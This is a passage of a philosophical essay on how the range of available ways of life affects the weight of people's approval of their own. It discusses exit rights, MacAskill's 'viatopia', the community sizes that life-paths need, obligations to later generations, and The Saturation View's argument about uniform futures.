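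The right to leave may then be of very little use. Hutterites are Christians who live in colonies and own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court of Canada refused expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its property. Someone who would have to start again at fifty with no money may not have the option of leaving, even with a right to leave.

Movement can also destroy the communities that people might want to move to. If each generation of a community has just enough children to replace itself and a fifth of them leave, 1,000 members will shrink to about 330 in five generations unless outsiders join. *Identity and Violence*, Blake's (2007) review of books by Sen and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, reports that both reject the view that cultures must preserve their borders against outside influence. They have good reason to, because such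 borders harm people like the girl in Sen's example. Making it easier to join shrinking communities would help keep them alive without trapping anyone.

### Viatopia and the options of a civilization

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a different reason for keeping options open. He asks what society should aim for after the arrival of *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. He recommends *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows which one that is. Similarly, a teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life, but she can know that a good education will keep her options open. MacAskill prefers this to aiming for an ideal society, because past ideals usually look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving problems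 one at a time gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

One condition MacAskill suggests for viatopia is "preserving optionality, so a wide variety of futures remain possible". The teenager will live the life she chooses, whereas a civilization's options belong to whoever decides its direction, and its members must live in the society that results. Suppose the settlement's council could build a port, a university or a monastery over the next fifty years and has ruled nothing out. The settlement then has several possible futures, but Marta, who is forty, will be ninety before any of them is complete, and she will pick apples until then.

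A civilization can widen its members' options by giving up some of its own. For example, if it permanently guaranteed everyone a free choice of occupation, it would rule out every future with hereditary castes, but people who would otherwise have been born into the lowest caste would have far more ways to live.

Some of MacAskill's practical proposals would help individuals more directly than others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy once AI matches human abilities, delaying decisions about how to govern space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary and slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities. Preventing autocracy would help Marta if an autocrat would have stopped her from leaving, but delaying decisions about how to govern space would not help her.

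MacAskill's provisional list of conditions includes keeping futures open and helping people reflect on their values and realise them, but he doesn't claim that keeping futures open gives individuals more choice. He mentions free choice of occupation as something people want whatever else they want, and a fuller account of viatopia could include it. One good reason to include it is that people who have known only one way of life are badly placed to judge which future is best.

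### How many people does a life-path need?

The number of people needed to sustain a life-path varies, because people need one another for different things in different practices. Orthodox Judaism, for example, requires ten men for certain prayers, but ten men would struggle to run a school, train a rabbi or find spouses for their children within the faith.

Two speakers are enough for a conversation in a language, but it takes many more to sustain the schools, workplaces and books that people need to live their whole lives in it. Spinner-Halev estimated that a culture needs at least a million people to offer a university education and a wide choice of jobs. Iceland offers both with about 390,000 people, which suggests that his estimate is too high, although Icelanders also rely heavily on English.

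A craft can survive in one workshop as long as each master finds a successor. If the chance of finding one is 70 percent in each generation, a single workshop has a 34 percent chance of lasting three generations. With ten workshops, the chance that at least one lasts is more than 98 percent, provided that each succeeds or fails independently. If machines took over the craft's market, all ten would lose their customers at once, so having ten would do little to protect the craft.

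A craft can also survive while being open to few people. If ten masters each work for forty years and train one successor, a place opens once every four years on average, and most young people who want to enter will find no vacancy. To stay a real option, a life-path therefore needs enough participants to keep it going and enough openings for a good share of the people who would want it.

AI could lower the minimum number of people needed to sustain some ways of life. A village of 200 can't support a hospital, but it could rely on machines for medicine and otherwise keep its own way of life. Machines would be less useful to a choir or a congregation, whose members want to sing or worship with other people.

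### Unused and revivable paths

Some options require almost nothing to maintain when nobody uses them. The right to leave a congregation still matters even if nobody has left for fifty years, because members who know about the right and could realistically use it are staying by choice.

A practice, by contrast, can't continue without people who practise it. If a council wanted to keep fishing available after everyone had lost interest, it would have to pay people to fish, so some people would still be taking that path. The council would usually do better to maintain the general means of starting something new, such as a broad education, spare land and personal savings.

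An unused path does not need saving if people have enough alternatives in the same area of life, but it matters more if it is the only alternative. The council should also ask why nobody takes it. People may have considered it and disliked it, or they may never have met anyone who lives that way. If eighteen-year-olds could spend a year in another community, their decisions afterwards would help show which explanation was right.

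People can sometimes restore an option after it has disappeared. The last traditional native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974. Enthusiasts had already learned the language from elderly speakers and recorded them, and a primary school that teaches in Manx opened in 2001. A child on the island can now grow up speaking it. But someone who was forty in 1974 and wanted to live among Manx speakers was in their late sixties when the school opened.

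A path that would take thirty years to revive is therefore an option for a community, and perhaps for its children, but it adds little weight to the approval of people already middle-aged. AI could shorten the delay by preserving more of what practitioners know and teaching it to anyone who asks. A learner could practise Manx with a chatbot, but could live in a Manx-speaking community only if the neighbours spoke it too.

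### People born later

Suppose a road reaches the settlement, and after ten years of coming and going, all 10,000 settlers vote to close it forever. Their approval has authority over their own lives but not over their grandchildren's. The same would be true of founders who had left a city to build the settlement.

Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* complicates this. Closing the road changes who meets whom, so after a few generations no one in the settlement would have existed without the closure. If their lives are good, they can hardly complain that it made them worse off. But the argument about approval doesn't depend on that complaint, because even people who owe their existence to the closure never had a chance to turn down life in the settlement.

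Later generations can reasonably claim an adequate range of options, though not the same ones their ancestors had, since social forms change anyway. They can also claim the knowledge and means to use those options before they have built their lives around something else. Nozick recognised that children complicate his framework, because somebody must ensure that they learn about other communities even if their own would rather they didn't. MacAskill's suggestion of making institutions explicitly temporary could also help. If the settlers closed the road for only twenty years, people who had grown up in the meantime could vote on whether to open it.

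### The cost of upkeep

Keeping ways of life going takes money and people that a society could use for something else. *Autonomy and Options* says that a society shows how committed it is to autonomy by how much of both it is willing to devote to this.

Cost is a good reason to let a particular path disappear, but a weaker reason to accept a narrow range. If each path needs 5,000 participants, the 130 occupations in the earlier calculation would need 650,000 people, fewer than one in 150 of a population of 100 million. The greater expense would probably be giving people access to these paths through language teaching, retraining and help with moving. AI could make much of this cheaper, but it could not increase the number of people, and 100 million people who each followed one path could maintain at most 20,000 paths of this size.

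A society may still decide that keeping a wide range of options requires too many sacrifices, and it may be right. But its members' approval would count for less than if they had more alternatives, because a good reason for limiting their options does not make up for the missing ones.

### Keeping poor lives going for other people's benefit

Suppose the council kept a lead mine open, staffed by miners who wanted to leave, so that the apple pickers could say they had turned mining down. This would wrong the miners by sacrificing them to make other people's approval more impressive. *The Reified Referent* raises a related worry about MacAskill's work on variety, that valuing variety for its own sake could encourage a wider spread between the best and worst experiences.

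But bad ways of life add little to anyone's range, because an adequate range consists of valuable options. We can test a doubtful way of life by asking whether the people living it would stay if they understood the alternatives and were able to leave. The miners would leave, so the council should help them do so and should no longer count the mine as an option. Monks who sleep on boards and eat once a day might well stay, in which case nobody is keeping them there for the benefit of others.

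Children are a harder case. A strict sect might give adults a life they would never leave while giving their children hardly any schooling. Any value the sect has to outsiders as an alternative doesn't justify leaving the children uneducated. If the sect could survive only by keeping them ignorant, it would be better to lose it as an option, though Raz's preference for gradual change is a reason not to break it up by force.

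### A uniform but better future

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a future in which everyone lives the same way, if people would have better lives in it than in a varied one. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill drafted from joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, contains an argument for this preference, although MacAskill rejects its conclusion.

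If three people who lead very different lives have wellbeing levels of 8, 9 and 10, raising them all to 10 is an improvement, because two gain and nobody loses. They then have the same wellbeing levels as three exact copies of the person who started at 10. If only the levels matter, the raised group and the copies are equally good, so the copies are better than the original group. MacAskill points out that if digital minds become possible, a civilization could fill the future with copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing from its resources.

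He finds this conclusion hard to accept, so he denies that only the levels matter. On his view, experiences add less value when many similar ones already exist. In a simplified version, x units of wellbeing from one kind of experience have a value of x ÷ (x + 1). A hundred units of a single kind are worth about 0.99. Twenty units of each of four unrelated kinds are worth 4 × (20 ÷ 21), or about 3.81, though they total only 80 units. In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that some readers simply think the copies are best, but asks them whether they would want variety within their own lives.

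This answer to the objection doesn't give anyone more options. By MacAskill's formula, the thousand sealed settlements could be worth a great deal regardless of what options their members had. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, a reader argues that a diverse world is better because the people in it benefit from meeting others unlike themselves. That explains why interesting neighbours are good for Marta, but she could have them without being able to live as they do.

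If autonomy is part of wellbeing, people in the uniform future lack something good, and a fair comparison has to count that against it. The objector can count it and still suppose that the uniform future is better overall. We should concede that it might be, just as the settlers may have the best life anywhere. How much weight people's approval carries is a separate question from how good their lives are.

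But the objector can't use the members' approval as strong evidence that the uniform future is better, or as permission for having brought it about. They would need some other way of knowing that it is better. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticises MacAskill's view, argues that people work out what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and that planners can't assemble this knowledge in advance. This argument may underestimate what a much more advanced science of wellbeing could discover. Still, anyone convinced that one way of life is best could offer it alongside others and see who chooses it. If everyone did, their approval would count for a great deal, though their great-grandchildren's approval would count for much less unless they too could live another way.
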